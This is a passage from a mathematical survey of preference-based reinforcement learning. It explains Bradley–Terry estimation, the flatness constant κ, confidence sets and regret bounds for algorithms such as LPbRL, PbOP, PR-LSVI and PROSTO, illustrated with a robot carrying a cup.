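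The penalty is necessary because the likelihood may otherwise have no maximum. Suppose the judge compares a dry crossing with a spill 20 times and always prefers the dry crossing. A larger estimated gap then always fits better, so no finite gap maximises the likelihood. With the true gap of 4, the judge makes the same choice all 20 times with a probability of about 70%. A penalty with λ = 0.1 gives an estimated gap of 3.9, while λ = 1 gives 2.1. We can tell from the data only that the gap is large, so the choice of λ largely determines the estimate.

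### Nearly certain choices and the constant κ

In the curvature formula, each comparison counts in proportion to the slope σ′ at its score gap. The reciprocal of the slope has a simple form:

1/σ′(x) = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ.

After n comparisons of two items whose scores differ by x, the standard error of the estimated gap is about √((2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/n). The number of comparisons needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ, which equals 1/σ′(x), where σ is the logistic function.

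| Score gap | How often the judge picks the lower-scored item | 1/σ′ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every second time (scores equal) | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 9.5 | 150 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 150 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 22,000 | 350,000 |

For the two largest gaps, the final column gives the number of comparisons needed for a judge to pick the lower-scored item about 16 times. Those rare choices provide nearly all the information about the size of the gap. A thousand straight wins show that one item is much better than another, but they aren't enough to tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 12.

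This is why an intermediate item helps when the gap is large. Measuring a gap of 10 directly takes about 37 times as many comparisons as measuring two gaps of 5 and adding them.

The flatness constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over all possible score differences, and it depends heavily on the range of the scores. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, point out that if scores lie between −5 and 5, κ exceeds 22,000, because two scores can differ by 10. Pacchiano and colleagues define κ over feature vectors up to the maximum length for one trajectory, but the difference between two trajectories' feature vectors can be twice as long. Their argument needs a κ that covers every comparison, so the range of score differences has to double. If the original range ended at 5, this raises κ from about 150 to about 22,000.

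### A confidence ellipsoid for the weights

The approximation by M⁻¹ suits a large set of comparisons fixed in advance. A learner that chooses each comparison based on earlier answers needs a guarantee that holds after every answer, whatever it chose to compare. Pacchiano and colleagues take this guarantee from *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020). In a logistic bandit, the learner picks one option per round and observes success or failure, and the probability of success follows a logistic curve. Replacing the option's features with the difference between two options' features turns this into a comparison problem.

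The guarantee assumes a known upper bound W on the length of w\*. For simplicity, suppose also that no feature difference is longer than 1. Define

V = κλI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and g(w) = Σᵢ σ(⟨xᵢ, w⟩)xᵢ + λw.

V resembles the curvature but leaves out the slopes. g is the part of the gradient that depends on w. The proof has three steps.

1. Bound the noise. At the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ the gradient is zero, so g(ŵ) = Σᵢ oᵢxᵢ. Subtracting g(w\*) gives g(ŵ) − g(w\*) = Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ − λw\*, where εᵢ = oᵢ − σ(⟨xᵢ, w\*⟩) is the difference between an answer and its probability. These differences average zero whatever came before, so they tend to cancel. A 2011 theorem about such sums implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vector u = g(ŵ) − g(w\*) satisfies √(uᵀV⁻¹u) ≤ β at all times, where β = √λ W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + n/(κλd))). This bound grows very slowly with the number of comparisons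 n.
2. Convert an error in g into an error in w. By the mean value theorem, g(ŵ) − g(w\*) = G(ŵ − w\*), where G is the curvature matrix with each slope replaced by its average between the two weight vectors. If every slope is at least 1/κ, then G is at least V/κ in every direction. Dividing by such small slopes can magnify the error by a factor of up to κ.
3. Keep the estimate within the allowed range. If ŵ is longer than W, the slopes may be smaller than 1/κ. The learner then replaces ŵ with w̃, the vector of length at most W for which g(w̃) is closest to g(ŵ). This at most doubles the error.

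Together, these steps show that with probability at least 1 − δ, after every comparison,

√((w\* − w̃)ᵀ V (w\* − w̃)) ≤ 2κβ.

The weight vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid centred on w̃. Each comparison adds to V in the direction of its feature difference, so the ellipsoid is narrow in directions where many of the compared trajectories differed and wide where they hardly differed. Apart from the slow growth of β, its width in a direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the learner keeps comparing trajectories that differ in that direction.

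### From weights to policies

To compare two policies, the learner needs the gap between their expected scores. Let φ(π) be the average features of the trajectories that policy π produces, and let v = φ(π₁) − φ(π₂). The true gap is ⟨v, w\*⟩ and the estimated gap is ⟨v, w̃⟩. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the difference between them:

|⟨v, w̃ − w\*⟩| ≤ 2κβ √(vᵀV⁻¹v).

A learner can therefore estimate the gap between two policies well even if it estimates some weights badly, as long as the policies don't differ in the corresponding features. The learner can use this bound to rule out policies and choose the next pair to compare, but it must know φ(π), and hence the transition probabilities. Estimating these from episodes adds a separate error that more answers from the judge do not reduce.

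For the rug and floor policies, v = (−1, 0, 0.3), because the rug saves one move and causes a spill 30% of the time. The rug policy's score minus the floor policy's is 0.7 times the gap between a dry crossing and a floor trip, minus 0.3 times the gap between a floor trip and a spill, or 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. With 100 comparisons of each kind, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.21, so the learner could easily pick the wrong route. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 450 of each. If the judge compared spills with dry crossings instead of floor trips, the standard error after 100 of each would be 0.32, because the judge's choices are more predictable with a gap of 4 than with a gap of 3.

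These figures come from the large-sample approximation. The ellipsoid gives much wider intervals. If the learner knows in advance that the gap between A and B is at most 2, then κ = 9.5. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, and without the factor of 2 because the estimate is already within range, the ellipsoid gives an interval of ±4.4 after the 100 comparisons, while the large-sample formula gives ±0.44. The ellipsoid's interval is so wide that it excludes no gap the learner hadn't already ruled out. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 takes about 80 comparisons by the large-sample formula and about 14,000 by the ellipsoid. Some of the difference arises because the ellipsoid's guarantee holds at all times, but most of it comes from κ, because the proof treats every comparison as if it were the least informative one possible.

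Faury and colleagues show how to avoid much of this loss. When the judge's choices are nearly certain, each comparison carries little information but also little noise, because the variance of an answer equals the slope σ′. The ellipsoid reflects only the first of these effects. They prove a new inequality that measures the noise with the curvature matrix M instead of V. They also use the fact that the slope of the logistic curve changes gradually, so the slope at one weight vector limits how small the average slope between that vector and another can be.

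In the resulting confidence set, a factor of 1 + 2W replaces κ, which for W = 10 means 21 instead of 22,000. The set is no longer an ellipsoid, because M depends on w. It can still be wide where the curve is flat, but the error in the worst direction now grows with √κ instead of κ. This matches the standard errors in the table, which grow with the square root of 1/σ′.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues extend the idea to scores that are not linear in known features. Their confidence set contains every candidate score function whose total log loss, the negative log-likelihood of the judge's answers, is within some threshold of the lowest. The uncertainty about a pair of items is the largest difference between the score gaps that any two functions in the set give for that pair. The threshold does not involve κ, and κ multiplies only a lower-order term in the resulting regret guarantee.

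The explicit constants are still very large. For 100 comparisons with scores between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is at least 900. Every function in that range has a total loss of at most 213 on those data, so the set excludes none of them. The theory correctly describes how uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, but M⁻¹ gives a more useful error bar for a few hundred comparisons.

### Margins and connections

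Often the learner only has to put two items in the right order. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse when the learner will succeed. They consider responses to a context, such as answers to a prompt, and test the learned scores on pairs from a distribution Q, which may differ from the distribution of the training pairs. How many comparisons are enough depends on the margin, which is the true score gap between the items in a pair, and on the connectivity of the comparisons.

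Connectivity is easiest to see with a finite list of items, drawn as a graph with a dot for each item and a line between any two that the judge compares. Thicker lines show more frequent comparisons. In the earlier example, B connects A to C. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of items, all the scores in one group can shift by the same amount without changing the fit, so the data cannot determine which group is better. Long chains also make estimates of score differences less accurate, because errors add up along them.

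For a general class of score functions, Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as

λ_conn = the smallest value, over pairs of functions f and g in the class, of (average squared disagreement about gaps in the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses to the same context).

A low λ_conn means that two functions can agree on almost all the training comparisons and still disagree at test time. For a finite list with a uniform test distribution, λ_conn is the number of items times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how hard it is to split a network into two parts. With ten items, λ_conn is 0.11 if only neighbours in a line are compared and 2.2 if all pairs are compared equally often. In the linear model, λ_conn is the smallest ratio, over all directions, of the features' variation in training comparisons to their variation in test responses. The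 average of xxᵀ measures the training variation, and V sums the same xxᵀ terms.

Their main theorem assumes that the class contains the true score function, that all scores lie between −S and S, and that the data follow the Bradley–Terry model in a particular way, with preferred and rejected responses drawn independently from two distributions. (A separate result describes what the fit recovers when no Bradley–Terry model is correct.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error in the score gaps of test pairs is then at most a constant times

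(1/λ_conn) × (1/σ′(2S)) × [R + log(1 + e^(2S)) √(log(2/δ)/n)].

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the n training pairs. The middle factor is κ again, since two scores can differ by up to 2S. For many classes R shrinks like 1/√n, and the bound on the squared error then shrinks at the same rate. By this bound, halving the typical error would take 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times given by the large-sample formula. The rate is slower because the bound covers classes far more general than the linear model.

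The learner orders two items correctly whenever the error in its estimated score gap is smaller than the margin, which is the size of the true gap. For any threshold k, the accuracy is therefore at least the share of test pairs with a margin of k or more, minus the share with an error of k or more. The share with large errors is at most the mean squared error divided by k². If the mean squared error is 0.05 and every margin is at least 1, the accuracy is at least 95%. If the margins are only 0.3, the guaranteed accuracy is only 44%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

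Pukdee and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data, with 16 items and true scores computed by a small neural network. To isolate the effect of the margin, they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. A network trained on comparisons based on the new scores was more accurate than one trained on comparisons based on the original scores, especially for pairs whose original margins were small. This advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

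The experiments varied connectivity by changing how often high-scoring items appeared as the rejected response, while keeping the true scores fixed. Connectivity was highest, at about 4, when rejected responces came almost uniformly from all items. It fell to 0.03 when they were almost always low-scoring and to 0.006 when they were almost always high-scoring. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This fits the definition of connectivity, which is based on the worst pair of functions in the class, and the true function may not be among those that are hard to learn.

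A further experiment multiplied all the scores by a constant. Larger scores widen the margins but also concentrate the preferred responses on a few top items, which lowers connectivity. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the scores were large, but not when they were small, because the margins then limited accuracy.

The researchers also fitted linear scores to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using fixed features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four fits on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, labelled by another reward model instead of people.

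| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that margin size and connectivity to the test pairs both matter. SHP had the smallest margins but outperformed the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which had much lower connectivity. UltraFeedback had less connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it performed best.

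Four datasets are weak evidence for a rule with two factors, and one pair of datasets does not fit it. PKU-SafeRLHF had slightly smaller margins than HH-RLHF and about a quarter of its connectivity, yet its accuracy was slightly higher. The connectivity estimates are also hard to interpret. By definition, connectivity should be 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback against its own test set was below 0.001. This is probably because the estimate depends on the worst direction among thousands of features, along which a sample of 10,000 comparisons may barely vary.

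## Learning while choosing which policies to compare

A confidence ellipsoid shows how far a learner's estimated weights may be from the true ones, but the learner still has to decide which two policies to run next. Suppose the robot with the cup can also stand still at the counter, which scores 0. Comparing the floor route with standing still reveals a good deal about the weights but adds 1 to the regret. Comparing the two routes adds only 0.1 but reveals nothing about the value of reaching the table. A good algorithm makes the high-regret comparisons early and stops once the answers can no longer change its choice of policy.

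### Eliminating policies

Pacchiano and colleagues call their algorithm LPbRL, for logistic preference-based reinforcement learning. In its simpler version the learner knows the transition probabilities, so it can compute the average features φ(π) of any policy. The uncertainty about the score gap between two policies is proportional to

width(π, π′) = √((φ(π) − φ(π′))ᵀ V̄⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π′))).

The matrix V̄ is built like the matrix V of the ellipsoid, except that each round adds the difference between the two policies' average features instead of the difference between the two trajectories that happened to occur. Each round has four steps:

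1. Estimate the weights from all answers so far by penalised maximum likelihood, and keep the estimate w̃ within the allowed length W.
2. Keep every policy that might still be the best. A policy π survives if ⟨φ(π) − φ(π′), w̃⟩ + γ · width(π, π′) ≥ 0 for every other policy π′, so that no rival beats it by more than the uncertainty.
3. Among the survivors, find the two policies with the greatest width between them.
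4. Run both, ask the judge which trajectory is better, and update V̄ and the data.

The robot's features are moves, arrival and spill, so the rug policy has average features (2, 1, 0.3), the floor policy (3, 1, 0) and standing still (0, 0, 0). Let κλ = 1 for simplicity. Before any comparison, V̄ is the identity matrix and the width is the ordinary distance between features: 3.16 for the floor and standing still, 2.26 for the rug and standing still, and 1.04 for the two routes. The learner starts with the floor and standing still because that pair has the largest width. After three such comparisons, its width has fallen to 0.57, while the width for the rug and standing still is 0.59, so the learner switches to that pair in the fourth round. Once the comparisons show with enough confidence that standing still is worse, the learner drops it and compares only the two routes.

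The multiplier γ is 2κβ + α, where κ and β come from the confidence ellipsoid. The proof that the best policy survives needs 4κβ, which changes the constants below but not the rates. The term α covers the difference between average and actual trajectories. A rug policy differs from the floor policy by 0.3 spills on average, but the judge sees only individual crossings, each with or without a spill. Over many rounds, the differences between average and actual trajectories roughly cancel. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V̄ is never more than 2V plus a multiple of the identity matrix that grows with log T. They set α = 20BW√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)), where B is the greatest length of a trajectory's feature vector.

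### Why regret grows as d√T

Suppose the true weights lie within the confidence set. The best policy π\* is then never eliminated, because no other policy has a higher true score and the test allows for estimation error. Let b be the width of the pair that the learner runs in a given round. Neither policy in the pair was eliminated when compared with π\*, so the estimated score of π\* exceeds each policy's by at most γ times the width between π\* and that policy. The estimated difference may be wrong by another γ times that width. The learner chose the widest pair from the remaining policies, which included π\*, so neither width exceeds b. Each of the two policies therefore falls short of π\* by at most 2γb.

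The last step is to bound the sum of the widths. Running a pair with a large width adds information in the direction where the learner lacked it, so that width shrinks. With a single feature and differences of length 1, the squared width after n rounds is about 1/n, and the sum of these squares over T rounds is about log T. With d features, there are d directions to learn, and the sum of squares is at most about 2d log T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the widths is then at most about √(2dT log T). The multiplier γ contributes another factor of √d, because a confidence set for d weights has to be wider than one for a single weight. Multiplying γ by the sum of the widths therefore gives d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

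The exact bound in Pacchiano and colleagues' Theorem 1 is

R_T ≤ (4κβ + 2α) √(2dT log(1 + TB/(κd))),

with high probability. The abstract of their paper states it as Õ(SHd log(T/δ)√T), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The S there is easy to read as the number of states, but the theorem does not depend on the number of states or actions. It appears to be the bound on the length of w\*, which the paper writes as S in some places and W in others. The number of steps H enters only through B, since a sum of H per-step feature vectors can be H times as long as one of them.

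A regret bound also gives a sample complexity. If the regret after T rounds is at most C√T, a policy drawn at random from those the learner ran falls short of the best by at most C/√T on average. So about (C/ε)² rounds are enough for an average shortfall of ε, where C grows in proportion to d.

The constants are far too large to use the elimination test as written. For the robot, the tightest possible values are B = √10 and W = √42, which make α about 4,300 in a run of ten million rounds with δ = 0.05. Even without the term with κ, the learner would have to compare the floor route with standing still more than four million times before it could rule out standing still, which scores 2 points less.

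### When the transitions are unknown

If the learner does not know how often the rug causes a spill, it cannot compute φ(π) exactly. The second version of LPbRL assumes a finite number of states, n_S, and of actions, n_A. The learner counts what follows each action in each state, uses the observed frequencies as a model, and computes average features under that model. It assigns an action it has tried N times in a state a bonus proportional to 1/√N, up to a cap. A policy's total bonus is the expected sum of these bonuses over an episode.

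The algorithm uses the bonuses in two steps. In the elimination step, they make the test more lenient, so that the learner doesn't discard a policy merely because its model of the environment is poor. When the learner picks the pair of policies to run, the bonuses favour policies that lead to rarely tried actions. The robot would cross the rug to find out both what the judge thinks of spills and how common they are.

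The cost of learning the transitions follows from adding up the bonuses. Trying one action N times costs 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, or about 2√N. Two trajectories of H steps per round, spread over n_S n_A combinations of state and action, give a total proportional to √(n_S n_A TH). Further factors come from the size of each bonus and from the way errors in the model distort V̄. Theorem 2 gives the result as

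R_T ≤ Õ(κd√T + H²√(n_S n_A dT) + H^(3/2) n_S √(n_A dT)).

The abstract again gives a different bound, Õ((√d + H² + n_S)√(dT) + √(n_S n_A TH)), and the theorem's bound is considerably weaker. For 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and 10 features, the terms in the theorem's bound that do not involve κ come to about 42,000√T, while the abstract's whole expression comes to about 740√T. Both bounds grow as √T, so the difference does not affect how fast the learner improves in the long run, but the paper proves the theorem's version.

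Neither version of LPbRL is practical, because the elimination step compares every policy with every other. With ten states, four actions and five steps, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, deterministic policies, even counting only those without memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids such a search by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state. This doesn't work for the width between two policies, because dynamic programming requires an objective that is a sum over steps, and the width is the length of a difference between total features, which can't be split that way.

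### Sampling a plausible score

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) avoids the search by using random sampling to choose the policies. The learner starts with a prior distribution over transition probabilities and per-step rewards and updates it after every answer from the judge. In each round, it draws a transition model and a reward function from the current distribution and finds the best policy for them by dynamic programming. It repeats this with an independent draw to get a second policy, then runs both and asks the judge to compare the results.

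The learner needs no separate rule for exploration. While it is unsure how bad a spill is, one draw may have a small penalty, so the robot crosses the rug, while the other has a large penalty, so the robot goes round by the floor. As the answers accumulate, the draws become more alike, and the learner more often runs the same good policy twice.

The method assumes finite states and actions and an additive score. A trajectory's features are its visit counts for each state-action pair, and the learner infers rewards by Bayesian linear regression on the differences between two trajectories' counts. The proof uses a linear link, under which the preference probability is one half plus a multiple of the score gap. This can hold only over a limited range of gaps, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

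Analyses of linear bandits did not carry over directly because both trajectories in a comparison add regret but only their difference is informative, whereas a learner that observes rewards gains information about every option it tries. Novoseller and colleagues instead compared each round's regret with the information that round provides about the best policy. They proved that regret, averaged over the prior, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but only asymptotically. In their experiments, the algorithm was competitive with existing methods. Posterior sampling also suits the case in which only the final policy matters. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find the best policy from recorded comparisons followed by online exploration.

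Xu, Wang and colleagues' more modular method, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020), explores the environment without rewards and uses an existing dueling-bandit routine for the comparisons. Their guarantee bounds the sample complexity for a finite number of episodes but, as Pacchiano and colleagues point out, depends on the routine's two conditions. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's probability of beating C is at least the larger of those two probabilities. The stochastic triangle inequality limits A's advantage over C to the sum of A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C.

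These conditions hold for single trajectories under the Bradley–Terry model, but they can fail for policies with random outcomes. The rug policy beats the floor policy in 53% of comparisons, and the floor policy beats standing still in 88%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the rug policy to beat standing still in at least 88% of comparisons. It does so in only 75%, because a robot that spills the water usually loses to one that does nothing.

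Kausik and colleagues prove that, when judges have a hidden state, a naive reduction from comparisons to numerical feedback that treats the numerical algorithm as a black box always fails. Their own reduction has to use that algorithm's internal workings.

### General preference functions and the eluder dimension

The methods above need either a short list of features or a table of states and actions. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that the judge's preference function and the environment's transition model belong to known classes of functions. The preference function takes two trajectories and returns the probability that the judge prefers the first, and it need not come from a latent score. The regret a learner must accept then depends on how hard it is to generalise from some comparisons to others, which the paper measures with the eluder dimension.

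The eluder dimension of a function class is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input is a possible surprise, even after the function's values at all the earlier inputs have been revealed. An input is a possible surprise if two functions in the class nearly agree on the earlier inputs but clearly disagree on this one. For an accuracy α, two functions "nearly agree" if the square root of their summed squared differences on the earlier inputs is at most α, and "clearly disagree" if they differ by at least α on the new one. The eluder dimension at accuracy α is the length of the longest such sequence at α or any coarser accuracy.

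For scores linear in d features, the eluder dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. Once the judge has compared a dry crossing with a floor trip, and a floor trip with a spill, often enough to settle both gaps, the learner can learn nothing new from comparing trips that reach the table. It can still learn from comparing one of these trips with standing still, because that comparison involves the weight on arrival. Once that gap is settled too, the learner has nothing new to learn about the robot's three features.

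A combination lock is the opposite case. A four-digit lock gives 10,000 possible functions, each equal to 1 for one combination and 0 for all others. Every failed attempt rules out only one combination, so the eluder dimension is about 10,000. The class is small by the usual standard, since the logarithm of the number of functions is only about 9. A learner therefore needs few random examples to predict well on similar ones, but may need thousands of attempts to find the correct combination.

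Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), follows the same plan as LPbRL. It fits the preference function by least squares and keeps all functions that agree closely with the fit on past comparisons. The uncertainty about a pair of trajectories is the largest disagreement between any two of these functions. The algorithm keeps a policy if, allowing for uncertainty, it could win at least half its comparisons against every other policy. The learner then runs the pair of remaining policies with the greatest total uncertainty.

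Learning the transitions needs a further idea. Similar algorithms for ordinary rewards fit the transition model so that it predicts the value of the next state, but without rewards there are no values to predict. PbOP instead uses, for each state and action, whichever value function makes the remaining transition models disagree most. Over T rounds, its regret is at most

Õ(√(d_P H T log N_P) + √(d_T T log N_T)),

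where d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes, and N_P and N_T are their covering numbers, the numbers of functions needed to approximate every member of each class. If both classes are linear, with d₁ features for transitions and d₂ for preferences, this becomes Õ(d₁√(HT) + d₂√T).

The flatness constant κ appears again when the link is logistic. Chen and colleagues bound the eluder dimension of such a preference class by d times the square of the ratio between the link's steepest and flattest slopes. That ratio is κ/4, so the preference term grows as κd√T, as it does for LPbRL. The dependence on κ may partly reflect the method of analysis. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the eluder dimension of generalised linear models, which include logistic models. They show that, as a result, the standard analysis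 cannot give first-order bounds, which become smaller on easy problems, but that a localised version of the dimension can. Their results concern bandits and reinforcement learning with numerical feedback, and do not establish whether the same change works for trajectory preferences.

PbOP also has a different target from LPbRL. PbOP's regret is the amount by which the best policy's win rate against the chosen policies exceeds one half, and this win rate is averaged over comparisons between single trajectories. PbOP would therefore learn to cross the rug, which wins most comparisons despite its lower expected score. This is appropriate if the aim is to please the judge as often as possible, but not if the score correctly measures how bad a spill is.

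In an extension, the learner runs n policies per round and the judge compares every pair of trajectories. For the same total number of trajectories, the preference term of the regret falls by a factor of √n, while the transition term stays the same. However, the judge has to make about n − 1 times as many comparisons.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient. It maintains a set of policies that may depend on the whole history and searches that set for the most uncertain pair.

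### Random noise in place of a search

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, gave the first algorithm for trajectory preferences with both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state and action. The score is the sum of the per-step rewards. A finite problem fits this form with one feature per state-action pair.

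The algorithm, PR-LSVI, estimates the reward weights by maximum likelihood and then adds random Gaussian noise to them. The noise is larger in directions where the compared trajectories have differed less. It changes a trajectory's score by ⟨φ(τ), noise⟩, and the typical size of this change reflects the uncertainty about the whole trajectory. The noise therefore acts as a bonus for exploring uncertain trajectories. Dynamic programming can handle this bonus because φ(τ), and hence the change in score, is a sum over steps.

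The learner also estimates the expected future value of each action by least squares, working backwards from the last step, and adds noise to the estimate. Where it has too little data for a sensible estimate, it uses the largest possible value instead. It then takes the action with the highest noisy value in each state. In some rounds the noise makes the best policy look worse than it is, but the proof requires only that the estimates be optimistic with a fixed positive probability.

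The learner compares this policy with the one it computed in the previous round. Each policy is therefore used in two consecutive rounds, so the proof only has to bound the regret of the sequence of policies once. Wu and Sun also see a practical advantage over the method of Christiano and colleagues, who drew both trajectories from the latest policy. As a policy becomes more deterministic, its trajectories become more alike, and comparing them gives less information.

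If the learner asks for a comparison whenever it is even slightly uncertain, the regret is

Õ(d³H^(5/2)√((κ + W²)T) + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)(κ + W²)^(3/2)),

where features are scaled so that no trajectory's feature vector is longer than 1. (A threshold for asking adds another term and reduces the number of queries.) Every step takes time polynomial in d, H and the number of actions, provided that the likelihood is easy to maximise, as it is for the logistic link.

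The leading term grows with √κ instead of κ, but the dependence on d is much worse than for LPbRL. With ten states and four actions, d = 40 and the part of the bound that does not grow with T exceeds 10¹³. Ignoring the constants hidden by Õ, the guarantee is therefore trivial for at least the first 10¹³ rounds. Wu and Sun say the dependence on d and H may be loose.

For the sake of efficiency, PR-LSVI also assumes that the score is a sum over steps, so it can't represent a judge who wants the robot to leave by the door it entered. For nonlinear problems, Wu and Sun propose a second algorithm. Like Dueling Posterior Sampling, it samples rewards and transitions from a posterior distribution, but it has a bound for a finite number of rounds. It also covers scores that are not sums, but they know of no efficient way to find the best policy for such a score, even with few states.

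### Broader guarantees

A more recent analysis improves the dependence on d. Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, propose Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning, or RTPQ. They prove that its regret grows as √T for general function classes. Their measure of difficulty, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, accounts together for two features of the feedback: it concerns whole trajectories, and it is comparative. For linear Markov decision processes this dimension is of order dH, and the regret is

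Õ(dH√T · max(H^(3/2), κ)),

if one reads their constant as the reciprocal of κ here. The factor d³ in PR-LSVI's guarantee has become d, although κ has replaced √κ. Mao and colleagues describe the bound as near-optimal up to factors that depend on the horizon and the problem.

Those factors can be very large. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the link is logistic, the scores of two H-step trajectories can differ by up to H, and κ always exceeds H^(3/2). At ten steps, κ is about 22,000 and H^(3/2) is about 32. If the whole trajectory's score lies between 0 and 1, κ is 5.1 and H^(3/2) exceeds it from three steps onwards. The bound is therefore informative for long episodes only if the judge's scores for whole trajectories stay within a narrow range.

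Other work replaces the list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The learner then assumes only that similar states and actions have similar rewards and consequences. In the one-step case, *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) uses a plan similar to LPbRL's. Its algorithm repeatedly compares the pair of actions whose preference is most uncertain, and at the end of each phase it eliminates the actions that are unlikely to be best.

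*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends the kernel approach to several steps. Its algorithm, PROSTO, resembles PR-LSVI. It fits the rewards with kernel logistic regression and adds a random function that varies most where the comparisons have been least informative. In each round, it draws two of these functions independently and uses each to choose one of the two policies. For the transitions, it adds an ordinary bonus instead of noise, since it can compute the uncertainty of each step separately.

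The main difficulty is that a kernel allows infinitely many independent features. The guarantee must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce, and the variety of these functions can grow quickly as data accumulate. Pavlovic and colleagues control this growth with strong penalties on complicated functions, tuned to the number of rounds. The random functions are too rough to belong to the assumed class, so the proof shows instead that each is very likely to be close to a function in that class.

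For the Matérn family of kernels, a standard choice, the regret grows as

κH^(5/2) T^(1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1))), with b = 1 + 2ν/m,

up to logarithms and a term with a smaller power of T. Here ν measures the smoothness of the functions and m is the number of coordinates that describe a state and action. The exponent is always below 1, so the average regret per round tends to zero, but it may do so very slowly. With ν = 5/2 and five coordinates, b = 2 and the average regret shrinks as T^(−1/12). Halving it takes 4,096 times as many rounds, compared with four times under a √T bound. With ten coordinates it takes about a billion times as many.

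PROSTO runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds. The best known method for numerical rewards divides the space of states and actions into small regions and treats each separately. Pavlovic and colleagues explain that this does not work with trajectory preferences, because the learner cannot know in advance which regions a trajectory will visit. They leave open whether another technique could reach the optimal rate.

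### Upper and lower bounds together

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and uses T for the number of rounds throughout.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling Posterior Sampling | Finite states and actions, additive score, linear link | Sublinear regret averaged over a prior, in the limit of many rounds | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues' method | Finite states and actions, strong stochastic transitivity, stochastic triangle inequality | Finite sample complexity | Yes |
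| LPbRL, known transitions | Logistic link, score linear in d trajectory features | (κ + BW)d√T | No, it searches all policies |
| LPbRL, unknown transitions | As above, with finite states and actions | κd√T + H²√(n_S n_A dT) + H^(3/2) n_S √(n_A dT) | No, it searches all policies |
| PbOP | Known classes of preference and transition functions | √(d_P HT log N_P) + √(d_T T log N_T), for regret in win rates | No, it searches all policies |
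| PR-LSVI | Linear Markov decision process, additive score | d³H^(5/2)√((κ + W²)T), plus a large term that does not grow with T | Yes, for the logistic link |
| RTPQ | General function classes; the bound shown is for linear Markov decision processes | dH√T · max(H^(3/2), κ) | The abstract gives no running time |
| PROSTO | Rewards and transitions smooth under a Matérn kernel | κH^(5/2) times a power of T between ½ and 1 | Yes, polynomial in T |

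No algorithm can improve on √T in the worst case. Wu and Sun take this from a 2023 result by Sekhari and colleagues on contextual dueling bandits, in which each round has a single step. If two policies' scores differ by about 1/√T, telling them apart takes on the order of T comparisons. The learner may therefore run the worse policy for much of the time, losing about 1/√T each round and on the order of √T in total.

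With d unknown weights, the lower bound rises to order d√T. Pacchiano and colleagues derive it from a known bound for linear bandits and a reduction between reward-based and preference-based regret. For linear transitions and linear preferences, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (d₁ + d₂)√T. This matches PbOP's guarantee except for a factor of √H on the transition term, which they conjecture a finer analysis of PbOP would remove.

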